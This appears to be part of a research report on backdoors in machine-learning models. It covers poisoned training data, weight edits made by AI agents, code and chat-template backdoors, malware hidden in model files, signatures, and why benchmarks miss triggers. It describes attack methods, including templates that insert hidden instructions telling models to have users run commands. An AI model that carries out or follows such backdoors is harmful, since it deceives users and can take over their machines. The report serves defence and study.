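Liu, Ma and colleagues attacked five networks, one each for recognising faces, recognising speech, estimating ages, judging the attitude of sentences and steering a simulated car. On average, the backdoor added 2.35 percentage points of error on ordinary test data. A particular roadside billboard made the simulated car turn slightly to the right until it left the track. With no billboard in sight, the car's steering error was the same as before the attack.

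On a laptop, the researchers' attack took roughly two to seven hours for four of the five networks. They describe it as taking minutes to hours, but the timings for the face network, the largest, add up to more than three and a half days, nearly all of it spent generating the substitute data.

This attack tends to leave a pattern in the model's mistakes. Liu, Ma and colleagues found that the original face network's wrong answers were spread almost evenly over all the people it could identify, while the backdoored network's were concentrated on the person the attacker had chosen as the trigger's output. The other backdoored networks showed similar patterns. A user could look for this pattern without knowing the trigger, but that wouldn't help if the backdoor produced a different wrong answer each time, as in the random-target attack on road signs.

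An attacker can make the altered model look better than the original. Liu, Ma and colleagues retrained VGG16, a well-known image classifier, on data that included a public test set. Its score on that set rose by 2.7 points to 71.0%, and the backdoor worked on 99% of triggered images. The researchers suggest the higher score might persuade people to choose the backdoored version. The improvement would probably not carry over to new images, because the model had been trained on the test images.

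### Somebody who edits the weights directly

Dabholkar and colleagues used AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to edit weights. The agents examined five published models, worked out which weights to change and designed triggers to match. Three of the models classify images as safe or unsafe to publish, and the other two read text in images. The triggers changed each colour value in the image by at most 4 levels, which a person would be very unlikely to see.

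The edited content-moderation models passed between 93% and 100% of triggered images that they would otherwise have blocked. The text-reading models gave the attacker's chosen answer, "1337", on 78% to 100% of triggered documents. The lowest rate, 78%, was on a set of shop receipts, where the trigger often failed on tall, narrow images. When it failed, the model produced a garbled version of the attacker's text instead of the correct answer. On ordinary inputs, the moderation models' scores changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the text-reading models' scores changed by even less.

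The smallest edit altered 13,829 of 4.3 billion weights. Every completed run cost less than $30 in fees for the AI agent, and the runs on moderation models took 1 to 2.5 hours. Anthropic's safety filter stopped one of the eight runs, in which Mythos was editing a moderation model called LlavaGuard. Opus edited the same model without interruption. On this evidence, a safety filter at one AI company gives recipients little protection.

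Such small edits may still be easy to find. Dabholkar and colleagues gave another AI agent the weights of each model and asked whether somebody had edited them. The agent could not run the model and had no unedited copy for comparison, but it flagged every edited model and none of the unedited ones. In the edited models, it found a few layers with unusually large weights compared with the layers around them, and connections that strongly favoured particular outputs, such as the word "Safe".

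This result is encouraging, but the paper gives no count of the clean models, and no false alarms among five models would mean much less than none among five hundred. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who was trying to avoid the inspector. Such an attacker could use the same tool to check an edited model before publishing it.

Users often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely (quantization), which may also reveal the edits. Most of the edited models broke down on ordinary inputs at one or both of the two compression levels tested, while the unedited originals continued to work. A downloaded model that fails in this way deserves suspicion. But one of the edited moderation models kept both its backdoor and its ordinary behaviour at both levels, so a model that still works after compression may still have a backdoor.

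### Somebody who changes the model's code

A downloaded model often comes with code that defines its architecture, and an attacker can put the backdoor there. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, did this to several kinds of model that combine images and text. They added a small calculation at one of the intermediate layers:

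altered values = ordinary values + s × P(x)

As before, P(x) is 1 when the trigger, here a secret word, is present and 0 otherwise, and s is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model toward what the attacker wants, such as violent pictures or favourable treatment of a brand. Without the secret word, the added term is exactly zero and the model gives the same answers as the original, so no accuracy test on ordinary inputs can reveal the change.

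The attacker needs no training data, only a small set of example prompts to calculate s. But the added operation has to appear in the model's definition, where another person or a program can read it. Briglia and colleagues recommend auditing that code as well as the weights, though they warn that the change can be small enough to pass for an ordinary part of a complicated model.

### How the routes compare

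| Who could do it | Access needed | Effort in the experiments | Where evidence might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of web pages or supplier of examples | A way into the training data | From 5 images to 0.1% of a huge text collection | The training data |
| Trainer, or insider who controls fine-tuning | The training process | A training run | The training data and records; sometimes lower accuracy on unfamiliar tests |
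| Person who retrains a published model | Its weights | A laptop, for hours or days | Mistakes that cluster on one answer; differences from the original weights |
| Person who edits a published model | Its weights | Less than $30 and up to two and a half hours | Odd weights in a few layers; differences from the original weights |
| Person who repackages a published model | Its code | A few example prompts and no training | The code |

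Anyone who can download a model can try to backdoor it by retraining, editing or repackaging it, without needing a position of trust. The attacker then only has to persuade people to use the altered copy. Because all three methods start with someone else's published model, a recipient who can obtain the original can compare it with the suspect copy.

That comparison doesn't help against poisoned training data, because the backdoor is already in the original. An honest trainer may not know about it. So even a recipient with good reason to trust a company's intentions has to ask where its training data came from and who else could add to it.

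### What the backdoor can do in different kinds of model

A classifier can only give a wrong label, so the harm depends on what the label is used for. A wrong label may open a door to an intruder or let a banned image through a content filter. The attacker also has to get the trigger in front of the model, for example by wearing the glasses or submitting the altered image.

A language model can produce false or slanted text, write insecure code, or help with a request it should refuse. These failures can be harder to notice than a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, since a biased paragraph or a program with a security flaw may look normal. Speech recognition carries a similar risk. Krčo and colleagues trained models to reverse the meaning of a target speaker's words by adding or removing "not", while leaving most of the transcript correct.

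A backdoor in an agent can lead directly to an action. The script in the experiments by Hu and colleagues sat on a server that the attacker would control, so the attacker could rewrite it long after the agent was deployed. Testing the model beforehand could not show what the script would eventually do. An agent that reads web pages can also encounter the trigger on any page where the attacker has written it.

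An agent can do damage without containing a backdoor itself. Krčo and colleagues altered a speech model so that it added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the target's words, and the request appeared in 96.9% of the target's transcripts. They then passed transcripts to agents running on unmodified GPT-4o and several unmodified Claude models in a simulated banking system. The agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. The recipient of a speech model therefore also has to know which other systems will act on its transcripts to judge how dangerous it is.

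## Checking where the model came from and what is in the file

An attacker can retrain, edit or repackage a copy of somebody else's model, so the recipient first has to check whether the file is the one its supposed maker published. In the 2019 version of the BadNets paper, Gu and colleagues examined two popular sources of pre-trained models and found that an attacker could have swapped the files in either one with little risk of detection.

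The first source was the Caffe Model Zoo, a list of 44 models, mostly for recognising images. A typical entry led to a page that described the model and linked to its weights, which were often too large to store in the same place. By convention, the page also gave a hash of the weights file, a short string of letters and digits that a standard program calculates from every byte of the file. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. A user can therefore check a downloaded file by comparing its hash with the published one.

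Of the 27 description pages linked from the list, 20 had no hash. The page for Network in Network, a popular model, had a hash that didn't match the model file. The page had 63 stars and 25 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues guess that the model's author updated the weights but forgot the hash, so this was probably a mistake. But an attack could have caused the same mismatch, and apparently nobody was checking. Caffe came with a script that checked hashes automatically, but it failed on 22 of the 27 models.

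The second source was the model library of Keras, a program for building neural networks. Keras downloaded the weights and had a hash for each model, but because of a bug it never checked the weights against the hash. To confirm this, the researchers replaced a model's hash with zeros, and Keras still loaded the model. They reported the bug to Keras's developers. In both libraries, an attacker who broke into the server that held the weights, or who intercepted a download over an unencrypted connection, could have replaced a model with a BadNet.

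### What hashes and signatures establish

A matching hash shows that the recipient has the same file as whoever published the hash. Comparing hashes can expose even the smallest weight edits in the experiments by Dabholkar and colleagues. But the hash and the file often come from the same web page, and an attacker who takes over the page can replace both. The comparison protects against tampering only if the recipient gets the hash from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

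A digital signature deals with this problem. The publisher has two matching numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. A program combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anybody with the public key can check the result:

check(public key, signature, hash of the file) = valid

An attacker who replaces the model file can calculate a new hash but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. Gu and colleagues called for signed models in 2019 and pointed out that distributors of ordinary software already had well-understood systems for signing.

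In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released Model Signing, a tool that hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so the signature covers the settings and accompanying code as well as the weights. The tool can work with Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an account the signer logs in to, such as an email address, and records it in a public log. With Sigstore, the signer doesn't have to guard a private key for years, and a company can search the log for signatures that somebody else has made in its name.

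Checking a model's signature uses only the file's bytes and doesn't run the model, so it can't detect a backdoor. A firm that trained a sign reader to misread stop signs that have yellow notes on them could sign the file, and the signature would be valid, because a signature shows who signed a model, not how the model behaves.

How much a signature helps depends on which of the earlier situations the recipient is in. It meets most of the needs of somebody who trusts a well-known laboratory and worries about altered copies. Somebody who has outsourced training to a firm they don't trust learns only that the file came from that firm, though the signature would make it hard for the firm to deny supplying the model if a backdoor were found later. If an outsider has poisoned the training data, an honest laboratory may unknowingly sign a backdoored model.

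Signatures also stop working when somebody converts a model. Developers of large language models typically publish the weights at full precision, and volunteers then compress them into GGUF, a format that packs everything needed to run a model into one file. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories (folders in which uploaders keep a model and its files). Compression changes nearly every byte, so the developer's hash and signature don't match the compressed file, and a recipient has to trust the volunteer as well as the developer. Recipients can avoid relying on the volunteer by downloading the signed original and compressing it themselves, though this takes longer.

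### Records of what a model was built from

Many published models are adaptations of other models. A lineage record lists a model's ancestors and, ideally, its training data and the people who worked on it at each stage. For ordinary software, the SLSA standard lets developers issue signed records of how they built a program from its source code. Fogel and colleagues note that open-weight models have no equivalent guarantee for the files that accompany the weights.

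On Hugging Face, uploaders fill in the name of the base model themselves, and they may leave it out or get it wrong. The origin of a model in a commercial product can be equally unclear. Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding program, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Nobody has suggested that the model contained a backdoor, but until its origin became public, Cursor's customers could not take it into account.

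A signed lineage record would make false claims riskier for the signer, who couldn't later disown them. The record would still be only as reliable as the people who wrote it. It would be most useful after someone discovered a backdoor in a popular model, when everyone who had built on that model would need to know.

### File formats that cannot run code

Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, can run hostile code when somebody opens the file. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only arrays of numbers with their names and sizes. Its loader rejects any file in which the declared arrays don't exactly fill the file's data section, so there is no room for an extra program at the end.

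The safetensors format is safe because it stores only weights, so the user has to get the architecture from somewhere else. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) studied more convenient formats that restore a complete model in one step, including some advertised as secure. They found six previously unknown flaws, including the first officially recognised vulnerabilities in Keras's "safe mode". Each flaw let a malicious file run any code the attacker wanted. They also surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that names like "safe mode" made users more confident than the software deserved.

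A recipient is therefore safest using a weights-only file with a standard library's copy of the architecture. Taking the architecture from the library also protects against backdoors hidden in the model's own code, as in the attack by Briglia and colleagues. Neither precaution affects a BadNet in the original sense, because its backdoor is in the weights, which safetensors stores unchanged.

### What the hubs scan for

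When Digregorio and colleagues described the main model hubs in 2025, Hugging Face had the most safeguards. It ran an antivirus program on every upload, listed suspicious components in pickle files, searched for passwords that people had published by accident, and used scanners from two outside security companies. Kaggle did not publicly document any scanning for malware. PyTorch Hub fetches models from wherever their authors keep them and doesn't store any itself.

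These scanners look mainly for hostile code, and *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) shows that they can miss even that. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two attackers. By the next day the models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total, though fewer people may have been affected because one person can download a model several times.

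A model chosen at random has about a one in 650,000 chance of coming from one of these five repositories, out of more than three million, but people don't choose at random. One attacker offered "uncensored" language models, which answer requests the original models would refuse. Anyone who wants one usually has to get it from a third party.

That attacker, whom Düzgün calls Mir2k, had added a Windows program to the end of each model file. The program gives an outsider control of the computer. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts listed in the file's header, so the models worked normally. In one of the two files, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for.

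A program that nothing reads is harmless until somebody starts it, so the attacker used the chat template to get users to start it. Language models process one long string of text, and the template is a short program that turns a conversation into that string, marking who wrote what. Mir2k's altered templates added a hidden instruction telling the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which unpacked and started the program. The attacker added these instructions on 26 November, after uploading the models. Anyone who inspected the template a few days earlier would have found nothing wrong, so recipients need to record the hash of the version they checked and use only that version.

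The second attacker's templates were closer to a backdoor. When a particular phrase appeared in the user's message, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. This works only if the model is an agent that can run commands. The user would see nothing unusual, because the chat window doesn't show text that the template adds.

In all five cases the harm came from the hidden programs and the templates. Düzgün's published detection tool can rebuild a clean file without changing any weights. The tool doesn't run the model, so its results can't be used to estimate how many models on the site have a backdoor in the weights.

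### Backdoors in the chat template

Several months before Düzgün's scan, Fogel and colleagues measured what an altered template can do. In their attack, the attacker takes a published model, adds fewer than ten lines to its template and uploads the result. If the user's message contains the trigger, the template puts a hidden instruction at the start of the text the model receives. Otherwise it produces exactly the same text as the original template.

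The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, using four programs that run GGUF files. The models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present. In another test, the models inserted a web address chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Performance didn't measurably change without the trigger. The altered files passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face.

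Fogel and colleagues point out that better-behaved models may be more vulnerable to this attack. The template places its instruction where the operator's instructions normally go, and developers train models to follow those. Filters that screen users' messages don't help, because the instruction isn't in those messages.

An altered template meets both of the attacker's conditions from the 2017 threat model without changing the weights, so a recipient who compared only the weights with the original would find a perfect match. But a template is text that a person can read, unlike billions of weights. Comparing it with the developer's version should be easier still. Fogel and colleagues counted more than a million GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 different templates, so most models must share theirs with many others. Models in safetensors also come with a template, which is the same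 kind of program stored in a separate file.

### Whether anyone has found a backdoor in the weights

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used public model. The most relevant sources are about Chinese models, which have attracted the most suspicion. In July, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the fear of hidden backdoors in these models "has never been established with any solid evidence". Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), which summarises an August article by Viola Zhou in the magazine Rest of World, also reports no documented case in major Chinese models.

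The known examples come from people who announced what they had done. Gaperon's developers published its language-switching triggers. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated how an altered model could spread, in a project called PoisonGPT. The company edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon but answered much as before on other subjects. Mithril then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", omitting the "h".

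In this report's terms, the trigger was a question about the moon landing. A signature would have exposed the copy to anyone who checked, because Mithril had no way to sign as EleutherAI. But the demonstration relied on people overlooking a missing letter in the name, and those people may not check a signature either.

The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for most kinds of attack. Investigators can eventually find what a computer virus does, but a backdoor leaves no trace in the model's behaviour if its trigger never appears. An April 2026 commentary in *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine about security, argued that no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor even in a medium-sized model. However, attackers may have had little reason to plant backdoors in a model's weights. Mir2k's hidden program could take over a computer directly, whereas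 a backdoor in the weights achieves nothing until the trigger reaches the model and somebody acts on the output.

### DeepSeek and politically sensitive words

The nearest thing to a real case concerns DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. The American security firm CrowdStrike found that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test with 50 programming tasks. The researchers ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, changing only a phrase about who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". A second language model graded the code. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, it was right 91% of the time about which code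 was vulnerable.

Without such a phrase, 19% of the code had serious vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. Each variation produced 250 answers, so the difference is roughly 20 pieces of vulnerable code. With 121 variations, a gap of that size could appear somewhere by chance. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several phrases, including those mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs and the religious movement Falun Gong, but doesn't say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. The baseline was also different in CrowdStrike's first results. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, which covered those results in September 2025, put it at about 23%.

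The evidence that DeepSeek-R1 treats some groups differently is stronger for refusals. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the task in detail before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so this behaviour must come from the weights.

The insecure code is a backdoor only if somebody put it there on purpose. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, raised that possibility in the title of its policy brief *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* reports another explanation, that the model learned from worse examples. Code connected with Tibet might come from less experienced programmers,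 and DeepSeek's safest code was for users in the United States.

CrowdStrike considers deliberate training unlikely. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave a certain way on one subject unexpectedly changes its behaviour on others. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A model trained to meet that requirement might have learned negative associations with Falun Gong, which then made it behave badly whenever the name came up.

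*Conditional misalignment* gives some support to the idea that trigger-like behaviour can arise by accident. In that 2026 study, researchers trained models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. However much insecure code the mixture contained, the models looked well behaved in standard tests. But when their instructions mentioned coding, they gave harmful answers, more often the more insecure code they had seen. This makes CrowdStrike's explanation more plausible but doesn't test it, because these models were trained on insecure code and went wrong on other subjects, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation is that political training led to insecure code.

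The flaw seems most likely to be an accident of training. An attacker who wanted to sabotage code for Tibetan organisations would presumably aim for more than eight extra failures in every hundred, and would choose a less obvious trigger than the word "Tibet". But a company that uses the model to write software has the same practical problem whatever the cause. CrowdStrike advises such companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks won't include the words that trigger the failures.

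### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) had spent seven months collecting documents and briefings, including from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well, and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They argue that a model may be harder to remove than a radio mast because people can adapt and rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

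According to Bot Mutiny's account of the report, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading model hub over the previous year. Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles around 80,000 conversations a day. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately.

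There is much less evidence of hidden behaviour. The committees' fifth finding is that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", which is close to a definition of a BadNet. Bot Mutiny, which read about 20 of the report's 50 pages, mentions two pieces of evidence for growing risks. One is research showing that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics, which sounds like the CrowdStrike result. The other is that a new model from the company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks, and that testers removed most of its safeguards for about $4,400. That is a serious danger, but it has little to do with backdoors because it comes from what people can openly make the model do. The report also has a classified annex, which may contain more evidence.

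The committees' 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. Both would help recipients of any model. The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, government contract work and the riskiest uses in critical infrastructure.

None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's questions for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies would, as always, ignore security to cut costs. The chairs had been more sympathetic in a July letter to DoorDash, which appears in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). They acknowledged that the models can offer competitive performance at lower cost.

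Most of the opposing arguments had already been made before the report came out. An article on the legal website Just Security, by the writer of a think-tank report on Chinese AI, rejected both banning the models and ignoring their risks, and called for more testing. By then, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published five evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, which found significant security weaknesses. In Britain, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advised the government not to follow if the United States tightened its restrictions.

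Running a model on a trusted server doesn't protect against backdoors, because the weights respond to a trigger in the same way on any server. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology whom Semafor quoted in July, argued that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. That argument does address the worry that users' data will end up in China. Airbnb, for example, runs its Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States.

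Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Rest of World that developers can train the censorship out of a model after its release. There is some evidence for this. Albergotti reports that CTGT, a company in San Francisco, trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that it did not repeat Chinese government positions. But CTGT tested only one pair of models, and CrowdStrike had found that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often showed even stronger political biases than R1. Censorship is still easier to deal with than a backdoor, because everybody knows which questions reveal it.

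A recipient can reasonably treat a model's country of origin, like a firm's reputation, as evidence about who might have influenced its training. But a product's label may not show that origin, as Composer 2's users discovered.

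## Testing accuracy, and why a backdoored model passes

A recipient who is satisfied with a model's origin and files will normally then test its accuracy on a validation set. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this test cannot detect their attack, because the validation set contains only clean images.

### What an accuracy score measures

Let q be the share of test inputs that carry the trigger. Then:

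measured accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × accuracy on triggered inputs

The last quantity is the share of triggered inputs that the model labels correctly, which is close to zero if the backdoor works well. An ordinary validation set contains no triggered inputs, so q is zero and the score equals the clean accuracy, no matter how often the backdoor works.

A few triggered inputs may get into the test set by accident, but they have little effect:

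points lost = q × (clean accuracy − accuracy on triggered inputs)

Suppose a digit reader has a true clean accuracy of 99.5%, and ten of the 10,000 test images carry the trigger. Then q is 0.1%, so the score falls by at most 0.1 points, to about 99.4%. Scores also vary by chance, depending on which images are in the test set. The standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is √(0.995 × 0.005 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.07 points.

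The model would make about 50 mistakes on a clean test set, give or take seven, and about 60 on this one. A user who only counted the mistakes would have no reason to worry, but one who looked at the 60 misclassified images might notice that ten of them had the same mark in the corner.

The road-sign network with the random-target backdoor was about 85 points less accurate on signs with the yellow square, so about one test image in 85 would need to have the square to lower its score by one point.

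### Why a larger test doesn't solve the problem

Suppose a user tests a model on 10,000 randomly chosen photographs of stop signs, and it classifies none of them as a speed limit sign. If the true rate of this mistake is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.03%, so the user can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.03%.

The conclusion holds only for photographs chosen in the same way as the test photographs. If one stop sign in a million has a yellow note on it, and a BadNet misreads every such sign, its failure rate on randomly chosen signs is 0.0001%, far below the user's limit. But an attacker can put a yellow note on any stop sign, and the failure rate on signs with notes is 100%.

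The user would need about three million photographs to have a 95% chance of including even one sign with a note. A model with 99.5% accuracy would make about 15,000 ordinary mistakes on them, and somebody would have to pick out the one mistake that the backdoor caused.

### Accuracy on each kind of sign

An overall score can hide a loss on one kind of input. For the road-sign networks that turned stop signs into speed limit signs, Gu and colleagues also published the accuracy on each kind of sign, measured on images without the trigger:

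| Network | Stop signs | Speed limit signs | Warning signs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89.7% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Yellow square | 87.8% | 82.9% | 93.3% | 89.3% |
| Bomb | 88.4% | 76.3% | 91.4% | 87.1% |
| Flower | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% |

The network backdoored with the bomb trigger had an average accuracy only 2.9 points below the clean network's, but its accuracy on speed limit signs was 12 points lower. With the flower trigger, average accuracy didn't fall, but accuracy on speed limit signs fell by 3.6 points.

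The averages weight each class by its share of the test images. They fit the other figures only if speed limit signs made up a little over a fifth of those images and warning signs nearly half. A large loss on speed limit signs therefore moved the average very little. In the flower network, a gain of 2.1 points on warning signs more than offset that loss.

All three networks backdoored to classify triggered stop signs as speed limit signs did worse on real speed limit signs. This might be a side effect of the attack, since the poisoned training data included many stop signs labelled "speed limit". But the random-target network, whose attacker favoured no class, also lost 5.1 points on speed limit signs. Speed limit signs may have been the easiest class to damage, perhaps because there were fewest of them.

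Chance could also explain the flower network's 3.6-point loss, but the bomb network's 12-point loss is much too large. If the test set was about a fifth of the 8,612 images, as in the later fine-pruning experiments, it contained nearly 400 speed limit signs. Two equally good networks would then often differ by two or three points on that class.

A user who could compare the bomb network with the honest one would almost certainly have noticed the problem. Without that comparison, a user would see scores of 88%, 76% and 91%, and might reasonably conclude that speed limit signs are harder to recognise. If a contract had required at least 85% in every class, all three backdoored networks would have failed and the honest one would have passed, but 85% is an obvious choice only to someone who has seen the table. With a minimum of 75%, all four would have passed.

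The user could train a simpler model in-house to get a better idea of what accuracy to expect. If that model did about equally well on all three kinds of sign, the supplier would have to explain why its own model did not.

Testing each class separately helps only if the backdoor has lowered accuracy on clean images from at least one class. It would not have exposed the digit network that classified every triggered digit as the next digit up. For each digit, that network's error rate on clean images was within 0.2 percentage points of the rate for a network without the backdoor. An attacker can also run the same test before delivering the model, and retrain it if accuracy on one class is low.

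### Trying possible triggers

Since the ordinary test inputs don't carry the trigger, the user could try adding triggers to them. This would have worked on the simplest BadNets, where the trigger is a single bright pixel. A digit image measures 28 by 28 pixels, so the pixel has only 784 possible positions. Trying each position on a few examples of every digit takes tens of thousands of test images, which a small network can process in minutes. Errors would have jumped when the pixel was in the bottom right corner.

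The number of possible triggers grows quickly with their size. There are about 1.6 × 10^10 ways to place four bright pixels. A computer that classified 100,000 images a second would need nearly two days to try them all on one image, which is feasible. But if each pixel can have any of 255 brightness levels, the same computer would need about 20 million years. These estimates cover only four-pixel triggers, and the real trigger might instead be a flower or a pair of sunglasses.

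Language models have even more possible triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^14 three-token phrases. At a thousand prompts a second, trying them all would take roughly 4,000 years.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) gives the example of a small language model that learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the prompt begins with the four-token trigger "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user's suggestion instead. Without the trigger, Khilar's backdoored models typically get about 88% of questions right, the same as before they were backdoored. The largest vocabulary in the experiments has 151,665 tokens, about three times as many as the smallest, so it allows about 90 times as many four-token phrases.

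Even a tester who happened to use the trigger phrase might not notice anything. If asked "Quartz ledger: What is the capital of Peru?", the model would presumably answer "Lima", because the question contains no wrong suggestion to agree with. To see the backdoor, the tester has to combine the trigger with a question whose answer the backdoor changes.

The search may be somewhat easier than these numbers suggest, because the tester may not need the exact trigger. The road-sign network was trained with only digital yellow squares as triggers, but it still responded to a real note. Khilar thinks it plausible that training a model to respond to one phrase also makes it respond to similar phrases.

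A tester who can guess what kind of trigger the attacker used has far fewer possible triggers to test. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) used triggers made of three words that are common separately but seldom appear in the same request. Someone who suspected this could start with the 5,000 most common English words, which form about 2 × 10^10 sets of three. Testing every set would take about eight months at a thousand prompts a second. Putting hundreds of the words into each prompt would be much faster, but a backdoor learned from ordinary requests might not respond to a long list of words.

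More sophisticated searches have not always done better than guessing. Khilar cites a competition in which programs used the model's calculations to guide their search for hidden triggers. Their recall, which measures how much of the true triggers they recovered, was about 0.16, roughly the same as for randomly sampled sentences. Other researchers try to reconstruct the trigger from the model's weights or internal activity, and have had more success in some settings.

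### Benchmark scores of language models

People usually compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed public sets of questions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, ARC has school science questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. As with any validation set, if none of a benchmark's questions contains the trigger, the score measures only performance on ordinary inputs.

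De Muri and colleagues put two kinds of backdoor into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One made it answer harmful requests when the three trigger words were present, and the other made it reply in French. Souly and colleagues also trained a Llama model to answer harmful requests only after a trigger, and they tested one of their poisoned models on several benchmarks.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied an attacker who publishes training data that adds a backdoor to a model. The data also improves the model's benchmark results, which the attacker intends as a reason for developers to use it. In one experiment, the trigger was a change in how a multiple-choice question's options were labelled. When the labels were in that format, the model gave whatever answer was listed as option A.

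| Backdoored model and benchmark | Compared with | Score of that model | Score with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Muri and colleagues, harmful answers, MMLU | Model before fine-tuning | 68% | 66% | 99% |
| The same, TruthfulQA | Model before fine-tuning | 55% | 46% | 99% |
| De Muri and colleagues, French replies, MMLU | Model before fine-tuning | 68% | 66% | 92% |
| The same, TruthfulQA | Model before fine-tuning | 55% | 55% | 92% |
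| Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | Model before fine-tuning | 61.3% | 63.6% | 95.8% |
| Souly and colleagues, ARC-Easy | Honestly fine-tuned model | 50% | 75% | 96% |

De Muri and colleagues conclude that their models still look attractive on standard benchmarks. That is fair for MMLU and ARC, but the harmful-answers model did much worse on TruthfulQA. Its four versions, made with different trigger words, scored between 45% and 47%, against 55% for the original. The French versions scored between 55% and 58%, so the loss seems to come from what the model learned to do, perhaps from the harmful answers in its training data. A user who compared the harmful-answers model with the original would notice the drop, but a drop on TruthfulQA has many possible causes.

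Most of these comparisons are with the model before fine-tuning, so they show what a person choosing between two downloads would see. They don't isolate the backdoor's effect on the score, because fine-tuning changes scores even when the data isn't poisoned. The rise from 61.3% to 63.6% doesn't show that a backdoor improves a model, since an unpoisoned version of the same training data might have raised the score further. Wu and colleagues also trained each model only once, so they can't separate small differences from chance.

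Souly and colleagues did include an honestly fine-tuned model, and their poisoned model scored below the original Llama model but above the honest one. On ARC-Easy, the original scored 95%, the honestly fine-tuned model 50%, and the model fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 scored 75%. The poisoned model also beat the honest one on two other benchmarks. Souly and colleagues suspect this is because its training data was more varied. They also note that neither dataset had multiple-choice questions, so both models often failed to answer with a letter. A user choosing between the two fine-tuned models by these scores would have picked the one with the backdoor. The scores come from one poisoned model and 100 questions per benchmark, but a 25-point gap is too large to be due to chance in which questions were chosen.

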